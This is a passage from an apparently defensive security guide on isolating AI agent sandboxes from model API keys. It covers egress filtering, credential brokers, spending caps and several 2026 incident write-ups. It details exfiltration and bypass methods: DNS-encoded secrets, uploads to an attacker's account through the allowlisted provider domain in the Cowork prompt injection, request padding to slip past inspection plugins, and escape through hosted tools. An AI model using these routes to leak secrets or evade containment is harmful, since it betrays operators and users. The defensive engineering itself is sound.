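Next, a malicious package tries to steal a secret with a name lookup. It requests the address of `c2VjcmV0.collector.example`, whose first part encodes a piece of the secret. Name servers would normally pass the query along to the server responsible for `collector.example`, which the attacker runs. The attacker could then read the secret from the name, even though the sandbox never connects to that server. Rule 4 drops the packet because it uses UDP, and rule 8 drops the same lookup over TCP.

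Docker's lookup service listens at an address inside the container, so queries to it might bypass these rules. V7 therefore also removes the usual lookup services from the sandbox and leaves all lookups to the proxy.

The proxy has to check its allowlist before it looks up a name, as V7's proxy does. Otherwise the package could request a connection to `c2VjcmV0.collector.example`, and the proxy's own lookup would deliver the secret before the proxy refused the connection.

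Finally, the package tries to connect directly to an unknown server at `203.0.113.7`. No rule accepts the packet, so rule 8 logs and drops it, and the connection attempt times out. If the package sent the request through the proxy instead, rule 7 would let it reach the proxy, but the proxy would refuse to forward it because the server isn't on the allowlist.

### Cloud metadata addresses

Many cloud machines can fetch information about themselves from a metadata service at `169.254.169.254`. On Amazon's cloud, this service can return temporary credentials for the machine's role, which defines what the machine is allowed to do. If the role can call models through Bedrock, untrusted code could get model credentials even though the operator never copied any into the sandbox.

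Rule 8 blocks a direct connection to `169.254.169.254`, but the proxy runs outside the sandbox and might be able to reach it. An attacker who controls the DNS records of a permitted domain could point the domain at that address and have code in the sandbox request the domain through the proxy. To prevent this, V7's proxy refuses to connect if a name resolves to a private, local or other non-public address.

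The proxy must also connect to the exact address it checked. If it looked up the name a second time, the attacker's name server could return a harmless address for the check and the metadata address for the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding.

### Filtering by address, hostname or full request

An allowlist can identify a permitted destination in three ways.

| What the filter checks | What can still get through | Main cost |
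|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | Requests to other sites at the same address | Someone has to update the list when addresses change |
| The hostname the client announces | Any request to the permitted site, and some requests that announce a false name | Traffic has to pass through a proxy or a filter that can read the name |
| The decrypted request | Data hidden in a request the rules permit | The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificates |

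The development container's firewall filters by IP address. According to Formal, its start-up script looks up each permitted hostname and allows connections to the addresses it finds. But many sites can share one address, where the server, often a load balancer, chooses the site from the hostname in the request. A rule meant for one of these sites therefore permits all of them. For this reason, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, call address and port rules "necessary but not sufficient".

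Sandlock, a sandbox for individual Linux processes, looks up each permitted hostname once at the start and uses that result for the whole run. This prevents DNS rebinding, but a long task could lose access to a service whose address changes.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends hostname rules instead for agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Microsoft offers these rules as a paid add-on, Google limits each hostname to 50 addresses, and Amazon's built-in network rules don't support hostnames. Podala Narasimha's sample policy allows a model endpoint by name, but it also lets the agent look up any domain, which leaves open the lookup channel that V7 closes. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works.

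A hostname filter usually reads the name from the client's request to the proxy or from the unencrypted start of the TLS connection. It doesn't have to decrypt anything, so programs that accept only a particular certificate keep working. But the client supplies the name, so the filter can miss domain fronting. It also can't distinguish downloads from uploads.

To inspect the full request, the proxy must intercept TLS, which causes compatibility problems. It can then apply rules to the method, path and content of each request. V7's proxy, for example, can allow an agent to read public repositories but block it from writing to private ones.

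A sensible arrangement combines these methods. The firewall permits only the proxy's IP address, which works well because the operator controls that address and can keep other services off it. The proxy then filters by hostname, and inspects full requests to sites where filtering by hostname alone would allow too much.

Filters can also have flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data past its allowlist. Researchers at the security company AIR reported the flaw in October 2026, and Vercel told them it needed time to find a patch.

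### Why broad domains are weak rules

A permitted domain is most dangerous if strangers can store data there. Publishing an npm package or creating a gist requires an account, but the attacker can include a token for their own account in the malicious code. Limiting the permissions of the operator's GitHub token doesn't prevent this.

Allowlist syntax can make a rule broader than it looks. In GitHub's firewall for AI agents, listing a domain also permits its subdomains, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*. This is convenient for `github.com`, whose API has its own subdomain. But listing the domain of a storage service that gives each customer a subdomain would be a serious mistake, because an attacker could get a permitted subdomain by opening an account.

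The firewall also offers bundles of domains, such as `python` for Python's package sites. GitHub recommends these bundles over listing domains one by one. They save work and reduce failed installations, but they may include sites that a particular task doesn't need.

In GitHub's firewall, operators can block individual subdomains even if the allowlist permits them. They can also turn on request inspection and permit only certain paths, such as `https://github.com/githubnext/*`. For a package registry, a rule that permits downloads and blocks uploads would stop code from publishing a stolen secret as a package.

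Removing the need to reach a domain is often simpler. In the failing-test example, the container image already includes the project's packages, so the agent needs to reach only the broker.

### The model provider's domain as an exit

Every agent has to reach its model provider, so operators who don't use a relay usually put the provider's domain on the allowlist. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor showed that attackers could use this entry to take files from Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work and runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

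The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because `api.anthropic.com` was on its allowlist. The attacker could then download the files from their account.

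The attack didn't need the user's key, so keeping that key out of the sandbox would not have prevented it. Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlisted domain as a grant of every function that code can reach there. Allowing the sandbox to call a model had also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account.

To fix the problem, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

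Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other API request. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. A proxy on the host would avoid this, and could still identify which sandbox sent a request if each sandbox had its own network connection, as V7's do.

A broker can also prevent this exfiltration by replacing the attacker's key with the operator's, so that the files go to the operator's account, where the attacker can't download them. Rejecting the request is better for detecting attacks, since an unexpected key is a strong sign that something is wrong. A relay that accepts only model calls blocks uploads altogether.

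Replacement works only if the broker removes every credential the provider might accept. Anthropic's API accepts keys in the `x-api-key` header, but some clients send a token in the `Authorization` header instead. A broker that overwrites one header and forwards the other could leave the attacker's credential in the request. The network rules must also block any route to the provider that avoids the broker.

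### GitHub's agent workflow firewall

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex on GitHub's automation service, combines a broker with an allowlist. By default, all programs in an automation job can read the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company wanted to keep secrets from agents, so it put the agent and the model keys in separate containers. Squid, an open-source web proxy, runs in a third container and filters traffic by domain.

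| Container | What it holds | Where it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The harness and placeholder keys | The API proxy, Squid and, by default, Google's name servers |
| API proxy | The real model keys | Model providers, through Squid |
| Squid | The domain allowlist | The internet |

The agent's base URL points to the API proxy, which is a relay. According to a mirrored copy of GitHub's *API Proxy Sidecar*, when Claude Code makes a model call, the API proxy removes any `Authorization` and `x-api-key` headers from the request, adds the real Anthropic key and sends the request to Squid. Squid checks that the provider's domain is on the allowlist and opens the connection.

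Before the agent starts, a script checks that no real model keys are in its environment and that the API proxy responds. If either check fails, the agent doesn't run. The first check should catch the common mistake of leaving a forwarded key in place.

The firewall works even if the agent ignores its proxy settings. According to the firewall's own documentation, GitHub's *Security Architecture*, rules in the agent's container redirect ordinary web traffic to Squid. Before the agent starts, the container gives up the privilege needed to change those rules. A second set of rules on the host drops traffic that would bypass Squid, including traffic from any new containers the agent creates.

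The host's rules also make most failures safe. If Squid crashes, the agent loses internet access. If the redirection rules fail to load, the host still blocks direct traffic. An attacker with full control of the host could remove its rules, but GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read the secrets there.

GitHub's rules for name lookups are looser than V7's. By default, the agent can query only Google's public name servers, so it can't query an attacker's server directly. But a lookup for a name under the attacker's domain would still reach the attacker, because Google's servers would pass the query on. To close this channel, an operator has to restrict which names the agent can look up, or leave all lookups to the proxy.

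An agent could also leak a secret through GitHub itself by putting it in a public issue or comment. GitHub's workflow gives the agent read-only access and holds its proposed changes until the agent finishes. Filters then look for secrets and replace links to domains that aren't on the allowlist. These checks apply only to changes the agent submits through the workflow. If the allowlist includes `github.com`, a malicious package might still be able to post there directly with an attacker's token.

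The model provider's domain could present the same problem. The API proxy and the agent both send traffic through Squid, and GitHub's example commands put `api.anthropic.com` on Squid's list so that the API proxy can reach it. GitHub's documentation says the agent can reach only the API proxy for model calls, but it describes one domain list that applies to all traffic and doesn't mention a separate list for each container. If Squid treats both containers alike, untrusted code could connect to Anthropic through Squid, bypassing the API proxy, and use an attacker's key, as in the Cowork attack. Squid doesn't decrypt the traffic by default, so it couldn't detect the key.

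Operators can test for this by sending a request from the agent's container to the provider through Squid, using a key from a second account they own. If the request succeeds, the agent can reach the provider without going through the API proxy. To prevent this, operators can configure Squid to accept requests for the provider's domain only from the API proxy's address.

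## What can untrusted code still do through a broker?

Untrusted code can still use a model key through a broker, even though it can't copy the key. In the failing-test example, the malicious package can send a request to the broker just as Claude Code does. The broker adds the key, and the provider answers and bills the operator. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* likewise treats much of the remaining risk as a matter of least privilege and the authorisation of actions. The operator therefore has to decide which requests the broker will carry out, how many, and for how long.

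### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can misuse its own authority on someone else's behalf. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler collected statistics about how customers used the language. To let the compiler save them, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

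A compiler let customers name a file to receive its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the developers would have had to anticipate every sensitive file without blocking legitimate uses. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file couldn't get the compiler to write to it.

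A broker that adds its key to any request is a confused deputy in the same way. Code in the sandbox names an endpoint, such as one that lists stored files, and the broker's key authorizes the request. A run token can work like a capability if the broker ties it to particular models and paths, because a request then succeeds only if the token covers it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to identifying which program is making a request. Claude Code and the package usually run under the same user account, so a token given to one is available to the other. Hardy treats this as a companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program receives the authority of whoever runs it. When Claude Code runs the tests, the package gets Claude Code's access to the broker. A token can limit what both programs do, but the broker can't use it to tell which one sent a request.

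Hardy's account is also a warning for anyone who writes filtering rules. Each new clause that let programs open files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. The rule eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A broker that forwards everything except known abuses could easily run into the same problem, while a short list of permitted requests is easier to check.

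### SSH agent forwarding

SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote machine, and users often prove their identity with a private key. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a program that holds the key and signs login requests with it. With agent forwarding, programs on a remote machine can send signing requests to the agent on the user's laptop, so the user can log in from that machine to another one without copying the key to either.

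Ylonen, Rinne and Lehtinen (2004) wrote in an early draft of the SSH agent protocol, *Secure Shell Authentication Agent Protocol*, that nobody can retrieve the key from the agent, but that access to the agent is "a power equivalent to possession of the private key" while the connection lasts. In the standard published in May 2026, *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, Miller likewise writes that an agent should prevent an attacker from copying keys, but that this may not stop the attacker from "stealing use of those keys".

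Attackers frequently exploit forwarded SSH agents. Miller's *SSH agent restriction* describes a typical case in which a user forwards an agent to a machine that an attacker controls, and the attacker uses the keys to log in elsewhere. The attacker usually needs no password, only the ability to connect to the agent. OpenBSD's *SSH-AGENT(1)* warns that root, or another process of the same user, can easily abuse the agent's socket. A relay on a socket or local port has the same weakness.

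The 2004 draft proposed limits much like those a broker needs, including an expiry time and a maximum number of uses for each key. The 2026 standard defines an expiry time and a confirmation prompt, but no maximum number of uses. OpenSSH's agent keeps keys indefinitely by default, and Miller wrote in 2022 that users seldom set expiry times or require confirmation. This suggests that a broker should apply its limits by default.

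OpenSSH 8.9 added a more precise control that lets a user specify where each key may log in. ssh-agent can verify the destination because the data it signs includes the server's identity. An attacker on a permitted machine can still use the key, but only for logins the user allowed through that machine.

Brokers have some advantages over SSH agents. A relay or an injecting proxy can read the whole request, including the model and any tools it specifies, but for a long time SSH agents could not reliably determine which server a login was for. Misusing a broker once is also usually less serious. A model call normally returns an answer and ends, while one signature from an SSH agent can give an attacker a session on a server, where they might install another way in.

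Miller's standard advises users not to forward an SSH agent to any machine they don't fully trust, but a broker has to serve code that operators sandbox because they don't trust it. A person also can't confirm every use of the key when an AI agent makes hundreds of model calls, so the broker has to enforce its limits automatically.

### Which control addresses which harm?

| What untrusted code can do | Main controls | What it can still do |
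|---|---|---|
| Run up charges | A budget for each run and a limit on simultaneous calls | Spend the budget, which may stop the task |
| Call unapproved models | A list of permitted models | Use the permitted models for anything |
| Read data in the provider account | Permitted paths and methods, and checks on references to stored data | Read whatever a permitted call returns |
| Send private material in prompts | Keeping the material out of the sandbox | Send anything it can read |
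| Use tools on the provider's servers | Disabling hosted tools and remote addresses | Use any tool the operator has allowed |
| Continue after the task | Revoking the run token | Leave running any work the provider has already accepted |

Provider-side caps can take effect late, but a broker can check its own count before it sends each call. Calls already in progress can still push spending over the budget, so the broker also needs a concurrency limit. Let *B* be the run's budget, *k* the number of calls allowed at once and *m* the most that one call can cost. If the broker refuses new calls once recorded spending reaches *B*, then:

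**total spending < *B* + *k* × *m***

With a $5 budget, four simultaneous calls and a maximum of $0.50 a call, a run can't cost more than $7. If the package could open 200 calls at once, the run could cost about $105. The broker can prevent the overshoot by reserving each call's maximum cost in advance, but it will then refuse some calls that would have fitted within the budget.

The formula works only if *m* is a real upper limit, so the broker has to cap the size of both prompts and answers. It must also charge each request at the rates of the model that actually served it, because routing and fallbacks can send a request to a different model from the one the agent named. UK AISI corrected Inspect's cost limit to do this in October 2026.

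A budget can also be too broad to contain a single run. Anthropic's gateway for its Claude apps sets spending caps for each developer, and its documentation gives the example of $500 a month by default and $100 a day for contractors. These caps help control a company's costs, but one hostile run could use up a developer's whole allowance. GitHub's draft *AI Credits Specification* includes both a budget for each run and a daily guardrail. An operator needs something like the daily limit if the same infected package could get into hundreds of runs, each with its own budget.

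For unapproved models, agentgateway, a gateway for AI traffic, shows how the control works. Each key that it gives a caller has a list of permitted models. If the caller asks for any other model, agentgateway returns a 403 error and charges nothing to the key's budget, because the request never reaches the provider. The broker should also restrict the catalogue of models, since a single API call revealed over a thousand fine-tuned model names in UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

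Untrusted code can reach account data mainly through proxies that check only the host before adding the credential. The example proxy in ZenML's *Credential proxy* adds it to any request for an allowed host, whatever the path or method. In front of a model provider, a proxy like this would let untrusted code list stored files as well as call a model. Permitting only the method and path used for model calls prevents it from listing files. The broker should also check the request body, because a permitted model call can refer to a file or an earlier answer stored in the account.

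What the package puts in a prompt is much harder to control. The package could send the provider the project's source code or a password it has found. This material goes to the operator's own account, where an outside attacker normally can't read it, and Claude Code already sends much of the repository there. The harm is greater if the sandbox contains something the operator has promised not to share with the provider, such as patient records. The broker's logs may also hold a copy. Filters can miss encoded data, so the only dependable control is to leave such material out of the sandbox.

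Hosted tools run on the provider's servers, so the sandbox's network rules don't apply to them. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* showed in August 2026 that code in an "offline" sandbox can still reach the internet through the inference service if the service's hosted tools have access. The company's fix applies the sandbox's allowlist to those tools too. Since October 2026, Inspect has refused remote MCP servers while an approval policy is active, because the provider would otherwise run their tools without approval.

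Providers keep adding tools, so a broker that blocks only the tools on its list will eventually miss one. Accepting only recognised request fields is safer, but a new version of the agent may fail until someone updates the accepted fields.

### Why can the sandbox read its own run token?

Claude Code has to send the run token with each request, so it must be able to read the token. Other code running under the same account can usually read it too. ZenML's example puts the token in the `http_proxy` setting in the agent's environment, and ZenML acknowledges that a prompt-injected agent could read the token and call the proxy directly.

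Hiding the token from the package would achieve little if the package could send requests through Claude Code's local port. It matters more to limit what someone outside the sandbox could do with a copy. The provider doesn't accept a run token, so a thief has to present it to the broker, and can't if the broker is reachable only from the sandbox's private network. A thief who could reach the broker would still get only the permitted models and the remaining budget. The token should also stop working when the task ends, which makes it hard to resell.

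An attacker may not need the token if the sandbox can reach a site where strangers can post messages. The package could collect the attacker's prompts from that site, send them through the broker and post the answers there. The budget limits how much this costs, but preventing it requires a tighter egress allowlist.

A copied token is more useful to an attacker when the broker has a public address, as Listen Labs' proxy does. Tying a token to its holder reduces this risk. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that issues short-lived tokens and checks who is presenting them. In the paper's tests, an attacker could steal and reuse a token under the default setup but not with this broker.

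This kind of check can stop an outsider, but it doesn't help much against a package in the same sandbox, which may be able to use Claude Code's identity as well as its token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that proof of possession, which shows that the caller controls a cryptographic key, doesn't establish that a model chose an action for an authorised purpose.

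The broker also needs to track each token's current state. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes signed tokens that contain the permitted action, the expiry time and the initial number of calls. Any server can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, but the signature can't show how many calls remain or whether someone has revoked the token. AGENTCAP's gateway therefore checks both before allowing an action.

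The host should revoke the token when it deletes the sandbox. An expiry time is a useful backup in case the host crashes first. Revocation doesn't cancel work that the provider has already accepted, such as a batch of requests to process overnight, so the broker has to block batch endpoints from the start. It does this if it permits only ordinary model calls.

### A policy for the failing test

For the task of fixing one failing test, an operator might give the broker this policy:

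```
run            fix-failing-test
token valid    until the task ends, 60 minutes at most
endpoint       POST https://api.anthropic.com/v1/messages
models         claude-sonnet-5-5, claude-haiku-5-5
budget         $5 for the run, $0.50 at most for one call
calls at once  4
hosted tools   none
references     no web addresses, stored files or stored answers
log            every request, including refusals
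```

The broker refuses anything the policy doesn't permit. Suppose it receives these five requests while the task is running, all with a valid run token and with most of the budget unspent:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sends the test output to `claude-sonnet-5-5` | Allow | The endpoint and model are on the list |
| The package sends the project's source code to `claude-sonnet-5-5` | Allow | The broker can't distinguish this from Claude Code's own request |
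| The package calls a larger and more expensive model | Refuse | The model isn't on the list |
| The package sends `GET /v1/files` to list the account's stored files | Refuse | The policy permits neither the method nor the path |
| The package calls `claude-haiku-5-5` with the provider's web search turned on | Refuse | The policy permits no hosted tools |

This policy can't prevent misuse like the second request. A stricter policy that blocked source code in prompts would also stop Claude Code from working. The current policy does keep the total cost below $7, and the source code goes only to a provider that would have received much of it anyway.

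It may be possible to spot the second request later in the broker's log. If the log contains a model call that isn't in Claude Code's transcript, something else in the sandbox probably made it. This comparison isn't conclusive, because hostile code could alter the transcript, which is also in the sandbox. The three refusals are clearer signs of trouble, since a correctly configured Claude Code has no reason to make those requests. Some early refusals may only mean that the policy left out something Claude Code needs, so it makes sense to try the policy on a trusted project first.

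### CapSeal

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that applies Hardy's idea of a capability to an agent's API and SSH keys. The agent opens a session with the broker and requests permission for a specific kind of action. If the broker's policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. The agent then submits the handle with its request, and the broker performs the action and returns the result.

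For web requests, the handle specifies the method, host, path and permitted structure of the body. In the paper's example, a handle for an OpenAI-style API allows only POST requests to `/v1/chat/completions` on one host, with a body that follows a set template. The broker rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies. These limits are narrower than those of a typical injecting proxy, and a template that omitted the fields for hosted tools and remote files could block both. The broker still couldn't determine whether the text of a prompt served the task.

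CapSeal is also designed to prevent the reuse of captured messages. Each request carries a sequence number, a timestamp and a random value that the agent may use only once. The broker uses the operating system to identify the process on the other end of the socket, so a program can't simply claim to be the agent.

Jin and colleagues set four security goals:

- The agent never obtains the secret or anything equivalent to it, such as a reusable session token.
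- The broker checks every action against the limits of the capability.
- Nobody can reuse a captured request in another session or at another time.
- The broker records each security-relevant event in a log that reveals tampering.

These goals depend on a trustworthy broker, policy engine, secret store and log, on an operating system that correctly separates processes and identifies callers, and on the attacker not having root access. Inside an agent's container, the attacker may have root access. If the broker ran on the host, the secret would still be out of reach, but code with root access in the container could pose as the agent and use its handles.

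Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly. In the web tests, prompts asking for the API key exposed it in every trial with the baselines and in none with CapSeal. All the systems completed every legitimate task. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, which is negligible when a model call takes several seconds.

The tests provide much less evidence about whether an agent can be made to misuse credentials it can't read. Jin and colleagues also tried to make the agent use its credentials on an unauthorised host or path, or run a forbidden SSH command. No attempt succeeded against CapSeal, but none succeeded against the baselines either, so we can't conclude that CapSeal's restrictions prevented anything. The reported upper bound of 3.7% on the success rate is consistent with about 100 trials and no successes.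 The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could change approach after a refusal. A more informative test would first find an attack that makes an agent holding the real key call a forbidden path, then try the same attack against CapSeal.

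## How can a broker leak the key it guards?

A broker can keep a key out of the sandbox and still send it to an attacker. Docker Sandboxes had a flaw of this kind for about eleven weeks in 2026. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found it and described it in the company's *CVE-2026-136998* on 30 November, the same day Docker released a fix.

### The approved domains that the proxy never checked

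The flaw affected third-party kits, whose credential requests the developer has to approve. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker Sandboxes has saved each approval in a record called a binding, which also lists the domains that may receive the key.

The proxy never read the saved domains, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). It checked only that a binding existed for the service, such as `anthropic`, and took the permitted destinations from the kit's current version. In simplified form, the proxy added the key to a request under these conditions:

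```
Faulty      the service has a binding
            AND the kit now names this host

Corrected   the developer approved this host for this service
            AND the kit now names this host
```

After one legitimate approval, the first line of the faulty check was always true. The kit's author controlled the second line and could change it in any update.

Version 0.55.0 compares the destination with the approved domains. 凤凰网's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) adds that this version checks approvals for API keys and OAuth logins separately, and treats a binding with no approved domains as missing.

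Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and a test server on one machine:

1. Kennedy approved a kit whose only destination for the key was `api.anthropic.com`.
2. Kennedy replaced the kit, at the same reference, with a version that named the test server.
3. Docker Sandboxes created the next sandbox without showing a prompt.
4. The proxy sent the dummy key to the test server in plain text.

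Deleting the first sandbox had not cancelled the approval.

This breaks origin binding even though the key never entered the sandbox, which held only the usual placeholder. The proxy put the real key into a request for the wrong host. An egress allowlist might have stopped that request, but Kennedy found that a malicious kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt.

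The policy log recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key. A victim would have had little to notice, so the absence of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring.

### Who was exposed, and what to do about it

The flaw was in every version from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux. Thirteen built-in integrations share the code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic one. Nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which keep secrets in a separate store, ever had the same flaw.

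An attacker didn't need access to the developer's computer, but the developer had to approve the service once and later start the altered kit. Some other protections worked. A kit could not pass itself off as a built-in agent, and the approval prompt defaulted to refusing.

According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), an attacker's kit could reuse an existing binding. Docker records bindings by service, not by kit, so approval given to an honest kit might also have worked for a malicious one. Kennedy didn't test that case.

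SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Waiting for suspicious activity seems too lax, because the log would not have shown the theft. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should probably replace their keys anyway, since upgrading does not protect a key that has already leaked.

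Developers can also pin a kit to an exact Git commit, so that its author can't swap in a new version unnoticed. Kits in Docker's older format deserve more caution because, according to an earlier version of Docker's credentials guide, they receive the credentials they declare without any binding. A better check on bindings therefore wouldn't apply to them.

### Why Kennedy and Docker scored it differently

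Kennedy rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 (High), and Docker rated it 5.6 (Medium). Part of the gap comes from using different versions of CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities. Kennedy's 8.2 is under version 3.1. Under version 4.0, which Docker used, Kennedy's score is 6.9 (also Medium).

The remaining difference is that Docker's score includes a serious leak of confidential data from Docker Sandboxes itself but no harm to any other system, while Kennedy's includes harm to the provider account that the stolen key opens. Nearly all the damage from a stolen model key happens in that account, so Kennedy's score is more useful to an operator deciding how quickly to upgrade.

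Kennedy first scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical), as though an attacker could reach it over the network, but corrected the score because the malicious kit is a file that the developer fetches.

### Settings that untrusted code can change

In Docker's case, a kit's author could edit the setting that controlled where the key went. An operator should keep such settings on the host, where neither a third party nor code in the sandbox can write to them.

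Making a directory read-only may not stop code in the sandbox from changing it. Docker Sandboxes lets operators attach a host directory without write access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), from the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how the directory stayed writable through a second path that ordinary code in the sandbox could find. If the directory had held a broker's configuration, the package that runs during the failing test could have added its own server to the broker's list of destinations.

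### Checks that fail open

METR lost its key through a dashboard whose broken login let everyone in. A broker fails open in the same way if it forwards a request it could not check.

Docker Engine, the program that runs ordinary Docker containers, had such a fault. A company can attach a plugin that inspects each command sent to the engine and rejects dangerous ones, such as a request to start a container with full privileges. Cyera's *One Megabyte to Root* explains that an attacker could bypass this protection by padding a request past a size limit, because the engine then didn't pass the request's body to the plugin. The plugin detected nothing forbidden and approved the request, which the engine carried out in full. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fault came from an incomplete fix for a similar flaw from 2024. Docker corrected it in version 29.3.1, and the engine now refuses any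 request that the plugin can't inspect.

Model brokers are likely to run into this problem in normal use, because agents such as Codex send the whole conversation with every call. If a broker checks only the first megabyte of a request for hosted tools, a hostile package could hide one behind a megabyte of filler. The broker should refuse any request that it can't read to the end, and its size limit should be high enough for the longest conversation the agent will legitimately send.

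### Keys in logs and error messages

Developers often log complete requests while debugging. If a broker logs a request after adding the key, the log contains the key, and so does any backup or bug report that includes the log. The broker can avoid this by logging the request before adding the key, provided it also removes any credential that the sandbox supplied.

Error messages can leak a key in the same way. Docker Sandboxes can run a command on the host to fetch a key, and by default it hides that command's error output when the first check fails. The `--show-error` option reveals this output, which Docker warns may contain sensitive information. Docker also warns developers not to type a secret directly into the command, because it can appear in the shell's history and in the list of running processes.

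A log can also record too little, as Docker's did. A useful entry names the credential without showing its value:

```
run=fix-failing-test  host=api.anthropic.com  credential=anthropic  result=allowed
```

With a `credential` field like this one, Docker's log would have shown an Anthropic key going to a server that didn't belong to Anthropic.

### Redirects that the broker follows

An injecting proxy can pass a redirect back to the sandbox, but a relay makes its own call to the provider, so its web library may follow the redirect automatically with the real key attached. Many libraries drop the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to a different host, but they may keep a header they don't recognise, such as Anthropic's `x-api-key`. Model calls rarely need redirects, so the simplest fix is to stop the relay from following them.

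To test whether a relay leaks its key when it follows a redirect, operators can use a dummy key and two servers of their own. They point the relay at the first server, which redirects to the second, and check whether the dummy key reaches the second server.

### A broker that the sandbox can reach too well

The sandbox has to reach the broker to make model calls, but it shouldn't be able to reach the broker's files, memory or administrative controls. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (September 2026) described two flaws in Docker Sandboxes that exposed host files or Unix sockets outside the folder the developer had shared. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0, and there were no reports of attacks. On a Mac, Docker stores keys in the system keychain, so reading ordinary files would not necessarily have revealed them. But code that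 can modify host files might edit the record of approved domains or a script the developer runs later.

Many gateways answer model calls and administrative requests on the same port. If the sandbox can open that port, a weak or unchanged administrator password may be all that protects the provider keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* recommends exposing only the endpoint for model calls and keeping the administrative pages on a private network. For a sandbox, this means giving the broker two ports and letting the sandbox connect only to the one for model calls.

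### Many keys in one place

A forwarded key exposes one account, but a broker may hold the keys for a whole company. METR's Middleman, for example, has access to more than a dozen providers. On a developer's laptop, Docker's stored secrets are global by default, so a kit that redirected a key would have taken the one every sandbox on the machine used.

*Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team published an account of criminals using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool built for testing a company's defences, to steal model keys.

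Amazon collected its evidence with MadPot, a network of decoy servers. Some of the decoys imitated a language model's API (GameBusiness.jp, *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉*, 2026). The attackers' agents mistook these for real model services and sent them prompts. Each prompt included the conversation so far, so Amazon could read the agents' instructions, the tools they had used and how far they had got. The records run from 3 October to 5 November.

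The agents were looking mainly for two kinds of software:

- **Gateways** such as LiteLLM, One API and New API, which pass model calls to many providers and can serve as relays.
- **Application builders** such as Dify and Langflow, which store provider keys so that the applications can call models.

The agents took over installations that nobody had finished setting up and tried LiteLLM's default master key. They also searched GitHub, package registries and container images for leftover keys. They sorted what they found into leads, keys that worked, and keys whose balance or other details they had confirmed. The stolen keys then went into the attackers' own gateway and paid for the agents' search for more keys.

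Amazon thinks with medium confidence that several groups linked to China were responsible. It says the attacks were new in their speed and persistence, but not in their techniques. Evidence from decoys shows what the attackers tried and how, but not how many real gateways had keys stolen.

GitHub's removal of ARTEX has done little to limit its spread. Researchers have since counted 8,427 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Some of the consoles may belong to legitimate security testers.

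### Attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

Other security companies have found attackers inside real gateways. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes intruders mining cryptocurrency on a cloud machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to call models through Bedrock. They could have done much more harm with that access. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft's study of such attacks, Gund and Maniath (2026) found intruders stealing credentials from LiteLLM gateways as well as mining.

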